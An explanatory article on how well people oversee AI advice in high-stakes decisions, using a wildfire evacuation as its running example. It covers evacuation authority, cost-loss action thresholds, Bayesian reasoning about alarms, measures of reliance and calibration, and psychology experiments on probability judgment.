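# Human judgment studies and the oversight of AI advice in high-stakes decisions

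## What it means to oversee AI advice on an evacuation

In human oversight of AI advice, an AI system predicts or recommends something, and a person checks the advice and decides whether to accept, change or reject it. Whether this works depends on how well people check the advice, which researchers have measured in human judgment studies in laboratories, hospitals, cockpits and offices.

Suppose that at noon a wildfire is burning in the hills upwind of a town. An AI system that combines satellite images with weather forecasts estimates a 30% chance that the fire will reach the town by evening, and recommends waiting. The official on duty can order everyone out now or wait for better information. To use the advice well, the official has to judge whether the 30% estimate is about right and whether a 30% chance is low enough to wait.

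### Who gives the order

In the United States, state and local governments are responsible for evacuation, and which officials can order one varies by state. The *Federal Evacuation Support Annex* (2025), a planning document from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, describes the range of these powers. In Georgia both state and local officials can issue a mandatory order, while in Alabama only the governor can. The governor of Illinois may only recommend that people leave. Kentucky allows the authorities to forcibly remove someone who refuses a written order and to arrest anyone who resists.

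California leaves most evacuation authority with local government. CDC's *California Mass Evacuation Laws*, a summary by the federal public health agency, lists sheriffs, police officers, local health officials and supervising lifeguards as holding some of it. Strictly speaking, their power is to close a threatened area. Under section 409.5 of the state's Penal Code, as published in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), a person who knowingly enters a closed area and stays after notice to leave commits a misdemeanor. A resident who was at home before the closure and refuses to leave commits no crime under that section, according to the Fresno County Fire Protection District's *evacuation guidelines and terms*. Evacuation orders in California therefore work largely because residents believe them.

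An evacuation warning is weaker than an evacuation order. California's emergency services office standardized the wording after differences in local terms confused residents during the 2017 and 2018 fires. Under its *Evacuation Guidelines*, a warning means there is a potential threat to life or property, and people who need extra time or have animals should leave at once. An order means there is an immediate threat to life, so everyone must leave now and the area is closed to the public. Officials can issue an order without a prior warning if the fire is moving too fast.

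So the official at noon has at least three options for each zone of the town. McChrystal Group's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) counted 90 warnings and 119 orders across the two large Los Angeles fires of January 2025. It also found county policies unclear and contradictory about who decides to issue either. That is a problem for oversight even before AI is introduced, because nobody can overrule advice without knowing that the decision is theirs. The U.S. Fire Administration's *National Wildfire Evacuation Planning Guidance* asks local planners to settle in advance who may issue a warning or order, who approves the text of the alert and who may send it. These may be three different people, and the AI advice may reach only one of them.

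### What the official knows, and when

The timing of the decision depends on a calculation set out in a March 2025 technical note from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. People can get away safely if the time from ignition to the order, plus the time the town needs to empty, is less than the time the fire needs to reach the town or its escape roads. If the total is greater, an evacuation will put some people in the path of the fire, and the official needs another plan, such as a place of refuge inside the town.

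In the noon example, suppose the fire is forecast to arrive at six. Residents need an hour to receive the alert and pack, and it takes three hours for everyone to drive out. The latest safe time to give the order is two o'clock, so the official can wait up to two hours for better information. But if the fire will actually arrive at four, the latest safe time is noon, and any delay puts people at risk. The three-hour estimate for the drive can also be wrong. The U.S. Fire Administration advises planners who calculate a minimum of two hours to consider allowing more time for bottlenecks and other problems.

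Some fires leave no time to spare. The Camp Fire of 2018 in northern California ignited at about 06:20, and by 08:00 embers were starting new fires in the town of Paradise, some 12 kilometres away. The main front arrived forty minutes later. The fire killed 85 people. Hurricanes are slower, so officials can plan backwards from when they expect the winds to arrive. The State of Rhode Island's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* explains that officials there aim to have people out of storm surge zones before 39 mph winds arrive, and in daylight.

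Information reaches the official in pieces, through radio reports from crews, 911 calls from residents, and newer sources such as live traffic video, remote sensing of the fire's edge, and social media. Planners try to prepare for this by setting decision points in advance. These are criteria that should prompt a warning or an order, such as the fire crossing a particular ridge or the wind changing. But the U.S. Fire Administration says that standard guidance on how to choose these points is "limited or non-existent". Planners and incident commanders choose them from experience, weighing the time the town needs against when they expect the fire to arrive. An official who wants to check an AI system's recommendation will often have no agreed rule to check it against.

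### What each mistake costs

People die when an evacuation order comes too late. Many residents in the Camp Fire were trapped before they received any warning, according to NIST. The Associated Press reported in *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) that warnings in Los Angeles in 2025 lagged while neighbourhoods were already burning, and that an outside review attributed the delays to a lack of resources and outdated alerting policies.

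Ordering a needless evacuation does less harm than failing to order a necessary one, but it still does harm. Hospitals and nursing homes have to move patients, workers lose income, and thousands of tired people drive at once on roads that were not built for so much traffic. FEMA notes that infants, older adults and people with chronic illness may be safer staying put, because the strain of moving can make them worse. The National Governors Association (2018) warned governors that a badly handled large evacuation can be a disaster in its own right. The attempt to empty Houston before Hurricane Rita in 2005 produced a traffic jam over a hundred miles long. *Can the law force you to evacuate in a disaster?*, an article on the legal information site Avvo, recounts that when Hurricane Harvey approached twelve years later, Houston's mayor, with Rita in mind, told residents to stay, while the governor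 of Texas encouraged those who could leave to do so.

Needless alerts also reduce trust in later ones. Emergency planners use the term "alert fatigue" for when people receive so many messages that they start to ignore them. Part of the harm from a false alarm therefore comes during the next fire, when people may ignore a warning they need.

Ordering an evacuation can make sense even when the probability of danger is well below 50%, because failing to evacuate when the danger is real can do far more harm than evacuating unnecessarily. The action threshold is the probability above which evacuating does less harm on average than waiting. If an AI system gives a probability of 30% and recommends waiting, its recommendation also depends on a judgment about how harmful each mistake would be. The official can reasonably accept the probability and reject that judgment.

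### Where AI enters today

So far AI mostly helps with tasks surrounding the evacuation decision. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) gives the best recent picture for the United States, based on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations between December 2025 and March 2026. Emergency managers most often used large language models, the kind of AI that writes and summarises text. They used them for research, translation, exercise scenarios and drafts of the action plan for an incident. One state official had cut the time needed to prepare a federal disaster request from several days to hours. The larger agencies and nonprofits also used software that detects incidents, interprets images or monitors social media. One city was building dispatch software that would send notifications automatically once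 a human had approved them.

AI comes closest to the decision itself in forecasting. *Can AI Replace Human Stakeholders in Emergency Management?*, Shams's review of 27 articles and reports, cites work from 2025 on detecting bushfires early and predicting the tracks of typhoons. Researchers are also combining computer models of fire spread with models of evacuation traffic, which would let a planner see which roads a fire is likely to cut, and when. Not all of these models use AI, but an AI system that gives advice on evacuation would probably draw on similar models and inherit their faults. The U.S. Fire Administration cautions that fire models can underpredict extreme fire behaviour. NIST adds that the uncertainties compound each time one model feeds another, from weather to fire to roads to the behaviour of drivers. The official may see only the final figure, such as 30%, and none of the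 faults or uncertainties behind it.

Emergency managers want more of this help. Greenberg and Anderson collected 40 uses of AI, and participants most often asked for predictive analytics to support decisions. Several wanted AI to compare the plan with the situation on the ground and identify triggers for action, and others wanted it to draft the public alert once a trigger had been met. A system that met all these requests would forecast the fire, recommend the evacuation order and write the alert.

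It is less clear who would check the AI's advice. More than half of local emergency management agencies in the United States have one full-time employee or none, and some staff already use language models through personal accounts. Managers told Greenberg and Anderson that they feared their staff, especially the less experienced, would miss errors in the output and base recommendations on them. Greenberg and Anderson recommend that a person validate AI output before anyone acts on it. One jurisdiction has an experienced planner verify what the model produces, which is sensible but only works if an agency has an experienced planner with time to do it.

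### The terms, applied to the fire

The official at noon is the overseer, the person with the authority and duty to check AI advice and to accept, change or reject it. AI advice here means any recommendation, alert or probability that an AI system gives the person who decides. An analyst who reads the 30% aloud in the control room but has no say over the evacuation order is not an overseer.

The overseer works inside a sociotechnical system, which is the people, rules, organisations and machines that together produce the outcome. In the fire, this system includes the satellite, the forecast, the dispatcher, the county code on who may sign an order, the phone network and the residents, who may or may not leave. A failure in any of these parts can undo a good decision. McChrystal Group found that a series of weaknesses added up in Los Angeles, with no single point of failure.

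The base rate is how often an event occurs in comparable situations, before anyone considers new evidence. If 5 of the last 100 fires that started in those hills reached the town, the base rate is 5%, and a forecast of 30% implies that this fire is six times as likely as usual to reach it. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. When a well-calibrated system forecasts 30%, the fire reaches the town about 30% of the time, so calibration has to be judged over many forecasts and cannot be determined from one fire.

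A false alarm, where the town evacuates and the fire turns away, doesn't by itself prove that the decision was bad. Nor does a miss, where the fire arrives without a warning. An official who orders an evacuation whenever a well-calibrated forecast puts the risk at 30% will raise a false alarm seven times in ten, but may still have been right to order every evacuation.

Over-reliance means following wrong AI advice when one would have decided better alone. For example, the official notices the wind shifting and is about to order people out, but waits because the system recommends it, and the fire arrives at four. If the official would have waited anyway, it isn't over-reliance, because the advice didn't change the decision. Under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice when following it would have led to a better decision. This would happen if the system recommended an evacuation order,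 but the official dismissed the recommendation as another glitch and the town burned.

Two tendencies can lead to these errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, as when an official sees a low risk on the screen and does not radio the crew on the ridge. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, as when an official dismisses a 30% estimate from the software but would have acted on the same estimate from a veteran fire chief. These tendencies don't always cause errors, since a person who never checks will still do well when the machine is right.

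### What human judgment studies can answer

Whether an overseer protects the town depends on three things that researchers can measure. The first is how well the overseer judges the probability of danger from the evidence, which researchers test by asking people for probabilities and comparing the answers with what happened. The second is whether the AI advice displaces that judgment. To measure this, researchers record what people think before and after they see the advice, or compare people who get it with people who do not. The third is whether the overseer catches the AI's errors, which experimenters test by mixing wrong advice with right advice and counting how much of the wrong advice people accept. An official who cannot judge the probability has little to check the advice against, and one who can judge it but defers to the AI protects the town no better.

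Hardly anyone has run such studies on evacuation orders. Shams found that most work on AI in emergency management was conceptual or confined to simulations and demonstrations, and that researchers had largely overlooked how decision makers determine when to rely on AI output and when to override it. Such studies are scarce mostly because large evacuations are rare, researchers can't randomly assign towns to receive good or bad advice, and it is hard to know what harm evacuated residents would have suffered if they had stayed.

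Much of the evidence comes from other fields because the measurement is easier there. In medicine, researchers can show the same scans to many doctors, with and without AI advice, and learn from later tests which patients were ill. In aviation, they can make an instrument fail at a chosen moment in a simulator. Office tasks and laboratory puzzles are less like a wildfire evacuation, but they allow hundreds of participants and let researchers control exactly when the advice is wrong.

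Findings from other fields apply only partly to evacuations. A radiologist may read thousands of scans a year and learn how many of them turned out, while an emergency official may order only a handful of evacuations in a career, under time pressure and in public. It would be unwise to expect an error rate from radiology to hold in a county emergency centre. A pattern that recurs in doctors, pilots and office workers is a better guide to what an official will do during a wildfire.

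## What probability theory requires of an overseer

Whether a 30% chance that a fire will reach the town justifies evacuating depends on how the cost of evacuating compares with the harm it prevents. Once an official has settled that comparison, probability theory determines when to evacuate. It also sets a demanding condition for when overruling an AI system does any good.

### The action threshold

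Suppose that evacuating costs C, in whatever unit the official prefers, and prevents a loss L if the fire arrives. An official who evacuates pays C whether or not the fire comes. An official who waits pays nothing if the fire turns away and L if it arrives, so if the probability of arrival is p, waiting costs pL on average. Evacuating is cheaper when C is less than pL, which is to say when

p > C/L

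The action threshold is C/L, where C is the harm that acting causes and L is the harm it prevents if the disaster occurs. If an evacuation would prevent 20 times as much harm as it causes, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. An overseer can also work backwards from a system's advice. Advice to wait when the probability of disaster is 30% makes sense only if L is less than about 3.3 times C.

Weather forecasters have used this reasoning for decades. *GenCast* (2023), which presents an AI weather model, credits it to Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977), and *MW-Nowcast* (2026) uses it to score six-hour AI forecasts of extreme rain. In *Principles of volcanic risk metrics*, Marzocchi and Woo (2009) applied it to evacuating the towns around Vesuvius. They estimated that a three-month evacuation would cost about 8,000 euros a person. They based the value of saving a life on an existing government offer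 of 30,000 euros to each family that moved out of the danger zone permanently, or about 8,600 euros a person. A long-term resident had roughly a 1% chance of dying in an eruption, so the offer implied a value of about 860,000 euros per life saved, which they rounded down to 800,000. They also estimated that, if the volcano erupted, evacuation would save the life of one resident in ten, a benefit worth 80,000 euros per person evacuated. Evacuation is therefore justified once the probability of an eruption reaches 10%, though Marzocchi and Woo point out that a scientist would regard 10% as weak grounds for announcing an eruption.

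The threshold depends on the values that go into it. Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026), in *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, cite official values for a life of 2.7 million US dollars in New Zealand and 12.5 million in the United States. If deaths made up nearly all of the loss and everything else were equal, the American figure would give a threshold less than a quarter of the New Zealand one. Marzocchi and Woo's threshold falls to 1% in a small area where everyone who stayed would die. They would also evacuate frail people earlier, because an eruption is more likely to kill them. But FEMA warns that moving can make frail people worse. That harm raises C, so their threshold could be higher or lower than their neighbours'.

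Marzocchi and Woo add that the threshold rises if many residents refuse to leave, because the evacuation saves fewer lives. But a household that stays at home pays for no hotel, so the cost may fall too. If it fell in proportion to the lives saved, the ratio would stay the same.

The formula also requires p to be a real probability. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) states that C/L is the best threshold for a perfectly calibrated forecast. Many AI systems produce scores between 0 and 1 that look like probabilities but aren't. Ardid and colleagues tested a machine-learning model that turns seismic readings into what they call a likelihood proxy for an eruption within 48 hours. At Whakaari in New Zealand, the cut-off that saved the most money was between 0.85 and 0.90, and it stayed there when they varied the costs. In one of their cost scenarios,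 a false alarm costs half a million dollars and a missed eruption has a one-in-five chance of losing 20 million, so C/L is only 12.5%. An official who evacuated whenever the score exceeded C/L would evacuate far too often.

### Whether to wait for the next forecast

The official at noon can also wait an hour for the next forecast. Marzocchi and Woo give a rule for this case. Let O be the odds that the next forecast will be lower, so O is 1 if the forecast is equally likely to rise or fall. The official should evacuate now if the delay would leave behind an extra share of residents greater than O × C/L. With even odds and a 5% threshold, the official should evacuate now if waiting an hour would stop more than 5% of residents from getting out in time.

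In the noon example, an hour's delay strands nobody if the fire arrives at six as forecast, but it could strand many people if the fire arrives at four. The rule is rough because it treats a rising forecast as though the disaster were certain and a falling one as though the danger had passed. But to apply it, the official needs to ask how many people the delay would strand, which traffic planners can estimate.

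### From an alarm to a probability

Some systems raise an alarm without giving a probability, and the official then has to work out how likely the danger is. Bayes' rule does this by combining the base rate with how often the system raises alarms in dangerous and in safe conditions:

P(threat given alarm) = P(alarm given threat) × P(threat) ÷ P(alarm)

In an invented example, a fire is burning somewhere near a town on 1,000 occasions, of which 20 are real threats and 980 are safe. An AI system flags 90% of the threats and 10% of the safe occasions. This produces 18 true alarms and 98 false ones, so the probability that an alarm is true is 18/116, or 15.5%. About five in six alarms are false because safe occasions are so much more common, but someone who remembers only that the system catches 90% of threats may expect most alarms to be real.

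If C is 1 and L is 20, every alarm warrants an evacuation, because the threshold is 5% and the probability of a threat after an alarm is three times that. Without an alarm, the probability is 2/884, or about 0.2%, and the official should wait. The total cost of each policy is the number of evacuations times C plus the number of missed threats times L, and *GenCast* scores weather forecasts the same way.

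| Policy | Evacuations | Threats missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate every time | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Never evacuate | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Cancel half the alarms at random | 58 | 11 | 278 |
| Follow the AI | 116 | 2 | 156 |
| Perfect foresight | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here. A system that never raised an alarm would be right on 980 of the 1,000 occasions, compared with the AI's 900, but it would lead to more than twice the losses.

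Each false alarm may also do harm later if residents start to ignore warnings. The alarms in this example remain worth following until the added harm per false alarm reaches about 2.5 times the cost of an evacuation. An official therefore has reason to ignore the alarms only if they believe the damage to trust is worse than that.

Real officials face similar proportions. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* models the paths of Atlantic hurricanes and the time coastal areas need to evacuate. Officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and in some places over 90%. Ardid and colleagues calculated that their eruption forecasts would have set off 40 false alarms at Mount Ontake in Japan before and around the 2014 eruption that killed 63 people, and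 would still have cut losses by about 90%. The 90% figure comes from a single eruption and assumes that people acted on every alert, so it is a limited test of the model. It better illustrates how much more harm a missed eruption can do than a false alarm.

### How good the overseer has to be

In the example, an overseer who cancels alarms at random increases the cost. Cancelling half of them raises it from 156 to 278, halfway to the cost of having no AI. To do better than following the AI, the overseer has to cancel false alarms much more often than true ones.

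Cancelling a false alarm saves 1, the cost of an evacuation. Cancelling a true alarm loses a net 19, because the town loses 20 but saves 1 by not evacuating. An overseer who cancels 60% of the 98 false alarms saves about 59. Cancelling three of the 18 true alarms loses 57 and cancelling four loses 76, so the savings cover at most three, or about 17% of true alarms. An overseer who spots most of the false alarms can therefore still do net harm by cancelling one true alarm in four.

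In general, this overseer must be at least 3.5 times as likely to cancel a false alarm as a true one. The same threshold applies to the evidence against a particular alarm. A ridge crew's report that the fire is subsiding justifies cancelling only if crews send such reports at least 3.5 times as often on safe occasions as on dangerous ones. Evacuating when the AI has not raised an alarm takes stronger evidence, at least 23 times as common before a real threat as on a safe day. In both cases, the evidence must be something the AI has not already used. An official who sees little smoke in the same satellite image the AI used, and treats that as a second opinion, is counting one observation twice.

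These requirements depend on the stakes. If L is 100 instead of 20, the overseer must be about 18 times as likely to cancel a false alarm as a true one, so hardly anyone should cancel alarms without very good evidence. If L is only 5, the threshold for evacuating rises to 20%, and a 15.5% chance that an alarm is true no longer justifies evacuating. Following the AI then leads to a loss of 126, compared with 100 for never evacuating, so even an overseer who cancels alarms at random improves on the AI.

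### When considering advice makes it worse

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, reached a similar conclusion about advice in general. They had in mind expert systems, programs built to imitate a specialist's reasoning. Their aid gives the right answer 70% of the time, and its user, working alone, is right 60% of the time. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, without being able to tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice the user has less time left to solve the problem, so accuracy falls to 40%. The combined accuracy is

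0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

which is worse than either of them alone.

If the user accepts 70% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%. That is higher than the user's accuracy alone but lower than the 70% from accepting all advice. If the user's and the AI's errors are independent, the highest possible accuracy is 88%, the chance that at least one of them is right.

The fall to 40% is an assumption that Lehner and colleagues offer only as an illustration. Without it, the user who accepts advice at random gets 65%, which is better than working alone but still worse than following the aid. The user with some discrimination gets 74% and now does better than the aid. The claim that considering advice can be worse than having none therefore depends on the fall, but even without the fall, accepting advice at random is worse than always accepting it. With the fall, a user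 who accepted all the right advice and rejected all the wrong would reach 82% rather than 88%, since the 88% assumes that the user is as accurate after a rejection as when working alone.

With the fall included, a user who accepts 22% of the aid's wrong advice must accept at least 78% of its right advice to beat the aid. Even a user who catches all of the aid's errors does worse than the aid if they reject more than about 29% of its right advice.

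Lehner and colleagues argue that we should assume users can't tell right advice from wrong unless there is strong reason to think they can, since otherwise the weaker problem solver would be outperforming the stronger one before doing any work. This is too pessimistic for evacuations, because the official may know things that the AI doesn't, such as that a bridge closed this morning, and checking an answer is sometimes easier than producing it. Still, anyone who says that an official will catch the AI's errors should have to explain what knowledge or checks would make this possible.

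Independence matters more than their paper suggests. They test a case in which the user is right only on problems that the aid also gets right, find a combined accuracy of 67%, and call the effect of this overlap small. But they assume the user's full 60% accuracy in this case and a lower accuracy in the case they compare it with. When both cases use the same assumption, overlap cuts combined accuracy from 74% to 67% if the user keeps the full 60%, and from 66% to 61% if the user's accuracy falls. Overlap also removes any chance of beating the aid, because the user never knows the answer when the aid is wrong. An official who learned to judge fires from the same models that feed the AI would be close to this position.

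The analysis counts every error equally, but some errors in an evacuation decision do more harm than others. An official who wrongly rejects a recommendation to wait causes a needless evacuation, while one who wrongly rejects a recommendation to leave may cause deaths. The percentages show whether an overseer improves accuracy, but judging whether the overseer is worth having also requires C and L.

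### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

When an official and an AI together do worse than they could, the official may be following the AI too often or too seldom overall, or following it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. These two faults have different remedies, and *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to separate them.

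One framework defines reliance as the share of cases in which a person goes with the AI, out of those where its recommendation differs from the person's own judgment. It then compares the person with an ideal decision maker who sees the same information and always picks whichever recommendation is more likely to pay off. The gap between their payoffs has two parts. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision maker would lose if forced to follow the AI as often as the person did. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

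Suppose an official and an AI disagree 100 times about whether to evacuate. In 60 of these cases the satellite has a clear view and the AI is right 90% of the time. In the other 40, smoke blocks the view and the AI is right 40% of the time. Always following the AI gives 70 right decisions. Following it only when the view is clear gives 78, the best possible. If the official follows the AI in 80 cases chosen without regard to the smoke, 62 decisions are right. An ideal decision maker who had to follow the AI 80 times would get 74 right. So the official loses 4 right decisions by relying on the AI too often and 12 by relying on it in the wrong cases.

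A supervisor who noticed only the excess might tell the official to follow the AI less. If the official cut back to 60 cases, exactly the right number, but still ignored the smoke, the score would drop to 54. Following the AI every time would raise it to 70. An official who can't tell the cases apart gains nothing from trusting the AI the right amount overall. A note on the screen that smoke is blocking the satellite would help.

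Guo and colleagues use "over-reliance" to mean following the AI more often than the ideal decision maker would. This differs from over-reliance in a single decision. An official can over-rely on the AI in several decisions a year and still follow it too rarely overall.

The distinction changed how some published experiments are read. Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on law-school admission questions and found that explaining the advice did not help, and they suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, where people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was so much better than the participants that even ideally combining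 their judgments with the AI's would barely have beaten the AI alone.

When every case is different, as with exam questions, the method partly fits the ideal decision maker to chance features of the sample. This can overstate the best possible score and inflate the losses. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together and reached the same conclusions. The method also requires a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, which an emergency centre will not have unless somebody asks the official to write it down.

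### Why a calibrated forecast may not be enough

An overseer may need more from an AI system than well-calibrated probabilities. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved that even with a perfectly calibrated AI, a sensible person who combines its confidence with their own may be unable to reach the best decisions.

In an invented example, an AI gives a forecast of 1% or 3% for each of 2,000 fires. The official is either calm or worried before seeing each forecast.

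| AI forecast | Official | Fires | Fires that reach the town | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Calm | 950 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 1% | Worried | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 3% | Calm | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 3% | Worried | 500 | 20 | 4% |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, because 10 of the 1,000 fires given 1% reach the town, as do 30 of the 1,000 given 3%. The official's worry is also informative, since fires that worry the official are more dangerous on average. But among the fires that worry the official, those given 1% are more likely to reach the town than those given 3%. This could easily happen. When the AI gives 3%, the official is often worried by the same smoke that the satellite has picked up. When the AI gives 1% and the official is worried anyway, the cause is often something the AI has missed, such as a crew's report that the wind has turned.

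With a threshold of 5%, the best policy is to evacuate only when the official is worried and the AI's forecast is 1%. This policy gives a loss of 750 in the units used earlier. Most people would find it perverse to evacuate at a forecast of 1% but stay at 3% when they are just as worried. If the official requires that a higher forecast never make evacuation less likely, the best available policy is never to evacuate, which gives a loss of 800.

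Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence aligned with the person's if this kind of reversal never happens. When both confidence levels are at least as high in one group of cases as in another, danger must be at least as common in the first group. They proved that with perfect alignment there is always a best policy under which higher confidence of danger never makes the person less likely to act on it. Their remedy is to calibrate the AI separately for each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the worried official would then see 10% instead of 1%, and the ordinary threshold would work.

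The remedy requires the official to record a level of worry before the AI gives its forecast. It also requires enough past cases at each level, and the revealing combination above occurred in only 50 of 2,000 fires. No county has records like that. The theory overlooks a simpler solution because it reduces everything the official knows to a single level of confidence. An official who remembers that the worry came from the crew's report, and knows that the AI has not received that report, can sensibly give the report more weight than the smoke.

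There is encouraging but modest evidence that alignment helps in practice. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) had 703 people guess the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 after seeing 21 of the cards and a calibrated AI forecast. They varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When people's first guess was poor, those in the better-aligned groups switched to the best guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points, but these groups had also seen different cards. The gain was about 2 points in a cleaner comparison, where the cards were chosen in the same way and only the AI's forecasts were realigned.

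Alignment should also make it quicker to learn how to use an AI. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, proved that with perfect alignment, a person only needs to learn one cut-off in the AI's forecast for each level of their own confidence. With four levels of personal confidence and ten of AI confidence, they would need to learn four cut-offs, while a person without alignment may have to learn the right decision for all 40 combinations. The proof assumes that people find out what happened whichever choice they made. This is largely true of wildfires, because anyone can see whether the fire reached the town. But the guarantees concern averages over many decisions, and an official who orders a handful of evacuations in a career will not make enough decisions to learn four cut-offs by trial and error.

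### What the calculations take as given

Probability theory can show that an overseer who cancels 60% of false alarms must cancel no more than about 17% of true ones, but it cannot show whether any official comes close to that. Researchers have to observe people to get the inputs to these calculations, which include the 40% accuracy after rejecting advice, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the independence of their errors from the AI's. Experiments have measured how far people's probability estimates are off and how often they catch an AI's errors.

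The calculations also assume that these inputs stay constant, but people's behavior may change. In the 1,000-occasion example, there is a 43% chance that the first five alarms an official sees will all be false. If conditions have not changed, the sixth alarm is as likely to be true as the first, and it still warrants an evacuation. But an official who has evacuated the town five times unnecessarily may well cancel the sixth evacuation.

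## Experiments on how people estimate probabilities

People often judge probabilities by what comes easily to mind. For example, they may conclude that an AI system has got worse after five false alarms in a row, which are weak evidence but recent and easy to remember. Psychologists have measured errors of this kind since the 1960s, mostly by giving people puzzles with a correct answer. Newer experiments add AI advice and measure how much it changes people's estimates.

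### Base rates and new evidence

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, asked people to read short personality sketches and estimate the probability that each man was an engineer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, if the group told of 30 engineers should answer 50% for a sketch, the group told of 70 should answer 84%. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. People did use the base rate for a man without a sketch, answering 70% or 30% depending on their group. But when a sketch gave no clue to the man's job, the typical answer in both groups was 50%.

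Doctors neglect base rates too. Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978), in *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Even if the test catches every case, someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, and 27 said 95%. Counts are easier to work with than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, found that people solved 46% of such problems when the numbers were counts of people and 16% when they were percentages.

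In other experiments, people revised their beliefs too little. Edwards (1968), in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing*, described a bag with 700 red and 300 blue poker chips and another with the colours reversed. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people estimate a 70% to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag, but the correct answer is 97%.

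It may seem odd that people give new evidence too much influence in one experiment and too little in another. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, offered a formula that allows for both:

log(final odds) = a × log(strength of evidence) + b × log(base-rate odds)

The strength of evidence is how many times more common the evidence is when the event is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the evidence a weight, a, of 1 and the base rate a weight, b, of 1. In the poker-chip experiment, the two bags are equally likely at the start, so the base-rate term is zero and the experiment can reveal only underweighting of the evidence. The engineer experiment reveals b, because both groups read the same sketches and only the base rate differed. A rough calculation from the averages puts b at about 0.12. People can therefore underweight the evidence and underweight the base rate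 even more.

The combined effect depends on the case. In the earlier wildfire example, 2% of fires were real threats, and an alarm was nine times as likely before a real threat as when there was none.

| Weight on the alarm | Weight on the base rate | Estimate after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 15.5% |
| Half | Full | 5.8% |
| Full | Half | 56% |
| Half | Half | 30% |

After an alarm, one error raises the estimate and the other lowers it. When the AI raises no alarm, both raise it. An official who gave the base rate and the AI's signal half their proper weight would then put the risk at 4.5%, close to a 5% threshold for evacuation, when it is really 0.2%.

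### Mental shortcuts or noisy memory

Psychologists disagree about the cause. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people replace a hard question about probability with an easier one, such as how closely a case resembles a type or how readily examples come to mind. This fits the engineer experiment, because how closely a sketch resembles an engineer doesn't depend on how many engineers are in the pool. It also implies that an official who once saw a fire jump a particular ridge will overestimate the chance that the next fire will jump it. But the account rarely predicts how large an error will be.

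Costello and Watts (2014), in *Surprisingly Rational*, proposed that people do follow probability theory but work from noisy memories. Suppose someone estimates a probability p by recalling past cases and counting, and misreads each case with probability d. The average answer is then

p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × d

Costello and Watts's theory assumes that people estimate probabilities by counting remembered events, and that they misread each one with probability d. If d is 10%, a true probability of 2% produces an average estimate of 11.6%, and one of 98% produces 88.4%. This drift towards 50% looks like a failure to revise. The theory also predicts that if you add someone's estimates for two events, A and B, then subtract their estimates for "A and B" and "A or B", the distortions cancel and the total should average zero. Costello and Watts found averages close to zero, even though people's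 separate estimates were biased.

A drift towards 50% can also produce some base-rate neglect. Giving half weight to both the alarm and the base rate is the same as working out the right answer and then moving it halfway to even odds. But drift alone would weaken the effect of the sketches and the base rate equally, and in the engineer experiment the sketches moved people a lot while the base rate hardly did. Both accounts are probably partly right. The difference matters because averaging several people's answers removes random noise but not an error they all make for the same reason.

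### Overconfidence, and why weather forecasters escape it

People also claim to know more than they do. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked business students to estimate unknown quantities by giving ranges they were 98% sure contained the true values. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so about 40% of the time. After the students saw their results and tried again, it still fell outside 23% of the time. An official who is sure that the town will take between two and four hours to evacuate may be making the same error.

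Overconfidence is worst on hard questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, found that overconfidence shrank as questions got easier and turned into underconfidence on the easiest. Some overconfidence is a statistical effect. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence*, showed that random error in people's answers can make the same data look overconfident when researchers group answers by the probability people stated, and underconfident when they group them by the true probability.

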